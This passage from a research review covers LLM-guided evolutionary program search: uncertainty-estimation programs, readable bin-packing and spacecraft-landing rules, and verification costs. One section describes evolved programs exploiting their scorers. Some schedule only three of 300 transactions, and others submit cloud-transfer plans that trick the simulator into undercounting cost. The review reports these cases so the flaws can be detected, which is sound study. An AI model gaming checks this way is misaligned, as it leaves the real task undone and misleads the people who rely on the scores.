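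In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) measured the relationship on a different problem. They evolved programs that estimate how uncertain a language model is about a claim, to catch false claims. Each program takes internal values from the model, such as the probability it gave to each word, and returns one number. Fitness was the chance that a false claim gets a higher number than a true one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. All the training claims came from one dataset, PopQA.

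The best evolved programs did significantly better than the strongest hand-made method on six of nine test sets and tied with it on one. Eight of the nine sets were not used in the search.

The prompt asked for programs with at most three features, meaning quantities calculated from the model's internal values. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B kept to this limit. Programs from Anthropic's Claude models typically had 10 to 30 features, and the best one had 36, yet the Claude programs generalised better. Among programs written by two of the six models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, longer ones also tended to score higher on held-out PopQA claims. The other four models, including the newer Opus 4.6, showed no consistent relationship between length and score.

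The held-out claims came from the same dataset as the training claims, so this result concerns overfitting to particular claims rather than to the whole dataset. There is also some evidence on the other eight datasets. Seleznyov and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find new weights for the features in two Claude programs. They conclude that the evolved weights generalised slightly better than the regression weights. Their figures support this for the program with the best test results, but for the other, which they chose as a more typical example, the regression weights did better by about the same amount.

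The programs were less useful for ranking whole answers, such as summaries and translations, by quality. On a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect, the best Claude program for claims scored 54.3, while the simple formula from which the searches usually started scored 54.4. The evolved programs had therefore improved on that formula for new collections of claims but not for a new kind of task.

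### What people learn by reading the code

Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that programs are easier to interpret than bare solutions and easier to deploy than neural networks, which typically need specialised hardware and are hard to verify. Reading the code helped them in mathematics. They simplified the cap-set program by hand into an explicit description of the 512 points. In a related search, they noticed that the winning program treated certain coordinates symmetrically and used this symmetry to construct better solutions.

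For the packing rules, Herrmann and Pallez use a stricter definition from earlier work, under which a method is interpretable if a person can predict its results correctly and efficiently. The threshold rule does fairly well by this standard. They restated it as Best-Fit among bins that would have less than 7 units left, and otherwise First-Fit among bins that would have more than 21. On 1,000 instances of 500 items, the restated rule used the same number of bins as the original 68.8% of the time, and the difference was never more than one bin.

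Herrmann and Pallez could follow each line of the evolved Weibull rule but could not tell why the program subtracts one bin's score from the next. They eventually ran it beside Worst-Fit, which puts each item into the emptiest bin already in use, and compared the two decision by decision. The Weibull rule usually opened a new bin when Worst-Fit would have left a gap smaller than about 20, a number that appears nowhere in the code. Herrmann and Pallez say they would have studied a completely opaque algorithm in the same way, and even their final summary differs noticeably from what the rule does.

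Both evolved rules avoid leaving gaps that are too small to fill. Herrmann and Pallez built this idea into a simple rule with two adjustable numbers, the largest gap that counts as a tight fit and the smallest gap worth leaving when the fit is not tight. With the best numbers for each distribution, their rule used 0.71% fewer bins than the threshold rule and 0.12% fewer than the Weibull rule on the distributions those rules had evolved for. With fixed numbers, it would be as specialised as the evolved rules, but finding new numbers takes a few minutes on a laptop. Sim and colleagues cite an estimate that one FunSearch experiment costs $800 to $1,400.

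A person can also work out, without running any tests, how badly the simple rule can fail. If the capacity is *c* and the smallest gap worth leaving is *b*, a stream of tiny items fills each bin only up to *c* − *b*, so the rule can use *c*/(*c* − *b*) times as many bins as necessary. If *c* is 100 and *b* is 21, that is 27% too many.

Herrmann and Pallez concede that they may have found the simple rule more easily because they knew that Best-Fit could be beaten. Their judgment of readability also rests on their own experience with a few rules. To test readability directly, one could give the code to a group of engineers, ask them which kinds of instance it will handle badly, and then run it on those instances.

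Readability is also the main argument for evolved control programs. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved a 59-line program that lands a simulated spacecraft. It succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 60% for a neural network trained with PPO, a standard learning method. However, its average reward was 144, compared with the network's 214. Each candidate's fitness was based on ten attempts. If the final success rates were too, they differ by only one landing.

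Guo and colleagues say that engineers could review and certify such a program, which they consider essential where safety is at stake. The code is easy to follow. Near the ground, for example, it fires the main engine whenever the craft is falling faster than 0.2 units, and this threshold doesn't change with gravity or engine strength. A reader can therefore suggest testing the program with stronger gravity or a weaker engine. Guo and colleagues report no test under changed conditions and did not ask anyone to predict the program's failures.

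### Programs that exploit the scorer

Some evolved programs fail even under the design conditions, because the scorer accepts incomplete work. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 logged runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. In one task, a program had to schedule 300 transactions so that they finished quickly. The highest-scoring program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three transactions. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same trick.

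Oved and colleagues reran the programs, counted the transactions in their schedules, and found that some were missing. They had compared each system with a simple alternative of the same total cost, in which the language model writes many programs independently and the best is kept. Excluding incomplete schedules reduced one system's best score from 5.06 times the alternative's to 1.02 times. A person reading the winning program might well have noticed the missing transactions, but counting them took little work and could cover every run.

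Running a program again doesn't expose every trick. In another task, programs had to plan data transfers between cloud data centres as cheaply as possible. The simulator calculated the cost from network data in the submitted plan instead of from the network it had supplied, so a plan could reach every destination and still be assigned a fraction of its true cost. A second run would give the same false cost, so Oved and colleagues had to compare the network in each plan with the real one. Like GenProg's damaging software patches, these programs satisfied everything the evaluator checked.

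A single run also doesn't reliably show which search system is best. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues found that on the data-transfer task, one system ranked last of three when each had one run but first when each had 40 runs.

Thorough checking is quick for some problems and very slow for others. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, give examples of both. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, and a computer can verify it in under a millisecond. Simulating a large computer network to test one design can take 11 to 27 hours, so engineers are tempted to score most candidates with a quick approximation. In a fluorescent protein example, a search guided by a fixed approximation raised the predicted score to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

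Janus uses approximations only to choose which candidates to test fully, and a candidate must pass a full test before it can become a parent. It also evolves the approximations as new results arrive. On five engineering tasks, it achieved 99% of the improvement of an ordinary search with 59% fewer full tests on average.

Mathematics sometimes allows a stronger check than testing, because a proof covers every input. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several. In some cases, it also turned its results for a limited number of input values into a formula for all input values. The researchers could combine AlphaEvolve with AlphaProof, which generates formal proofs.
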